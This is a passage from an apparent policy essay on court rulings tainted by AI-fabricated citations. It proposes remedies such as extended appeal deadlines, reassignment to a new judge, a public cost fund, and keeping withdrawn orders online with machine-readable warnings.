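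An appeal court should normally deal with a misread precedent. Judges disagree in good faith about what earlier decisions mean, and discipline would discourage them from taking unpopular views. If an AI system supplied the interpretation and nobody read the case, the judge and the drafter are more seriously at fault, because they failed to do their work. An outsider cannot tell from the opinion which of these happened. A record of which cases somebody had read would help, though few chambers would want to show it to a complainant.

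The missing defence is the hardest error for a checker to see and the easiest for the company's lawyer, but the lawyer normally sees the ruling only after it issues. Many California trial courts post tentative rulings on motions so that the parties can respond at a hearing before the judge makes a final decision. Doing the same with long AI-assisted drafts would let the losing side, which found the false material in most of the known cases, check the draft before any harm was done. Some lawyers would repeat their whole argument, and litigants without a lawyer would benefit less.

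### What the losing party needs

Holding someone responsible in any of these ways does not correct the ruling. The Arizona Commission on Judicial Conduct (2025) explains that it cannot overturn a decision, assign a new judge or award money, and that a complaint does not replace an appeal. The losing party may therefore still be bound by the order even if the judge is reprimanded.

Parties most urgently need more time to challenge a faulty ruling. In federal civil cases, a party usually has 28 days to ask a trial judge to change a judgment and 30 days to appeal. The drug company's lawyers in *CorMedix* used 22 of those days, and a tenant without a lawyer might need much longer. When a court discovers a fabrication in one of its rulings, it should promptly tell both sides, and the deadlines should restart from that notice.

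The party also needs a new decision by someone who has read the file. The quickest way to get one is often to send the case back to the same judge, as the Georgia court did in *Shahid*. But a judge who has publicly defended the first result may want to reach it again. Louisiana's prisoners got their second review from the court that had mishandled their petitions, and none of them won relief. According to Arrington, the Fifth Circuit described reassignment as an extraordinary power that it rarely uses, but found that the Mississippi case met both of its tests. That caution is sensible, because a new judge must learn the case from the start, and some parties would exploit an error to escape a judge they dislike. Reassignment makes most sense when the false material was central or the judge resisted correcting it.

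The side that won the original order deserves some protection too. The Mississippi plaintiffs had not caused the errors, but *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (Bates, 2026) reported that parts of the law could take effect after the appeal. False material was not the only fault in that case, but where it is, an appeal court could leave the order in force for a few weeks while another judge reconsiders it, if the delay would not seriously harm the other side.

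A court can order a lawyer whose draft caused an error to pay the other side's costs, but if the judge's own staff caused it, immunity usually leaves the losing party to pay. A public fund could refund the appeal fee and pay reasonable legal costs when a court withdraws or cancels a ruling because of fabricated material. Most US states already compensate people they wrongly imprisoned, without making the trial judge pay. A fund would put the cost on the institution that sets the workload and buys the tools, and would not threaten judges' independence.

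### Keeping the flawed order

Wingate removed his first order so that people, especially those without lawyers, would not cite it. He also pointed out that the docket noted the replacement and that no policy told him how to mark a corrected opinion.

These concerns are a better reason to put a clear warning on the order than to remove it. Scientific journals face the same problem with retracted articles, and they commonly leave them online with "retracted" printed across each page. A court could do this with a withdrawn order and link it to the replacement. Grassley asked both judges to put their original rulings back on the docket, and Wingate replied that he would not.

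An appeal court needs the original to judge what went wrong, and should not have to depend on one side having kept a copy. Wingate's first order was also in force for about three days, and people were entitled to know what it had required of them. The replacement carried the original's date, so a reader who found only the second version could think the judge had signed it on 20 July. Researchers and court officials also need the originals to find out how often such errors happen.

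Removing a bad order does not reliably keep it out of circulation, because lawyers, reporters and legal databases may have copied it within hours. Anyone who finds a copy then has no official page explaining that the court withdrew it. The order should stay online with a warning that software can read, since research tools might otherwise pick up the false text, as Westlaw and Lexis did with the invented *Varghese* opinion. Courts would still need exceptions for confidential information and false statements about real people, where a clerk could black out the harmful passage and leave the rest.
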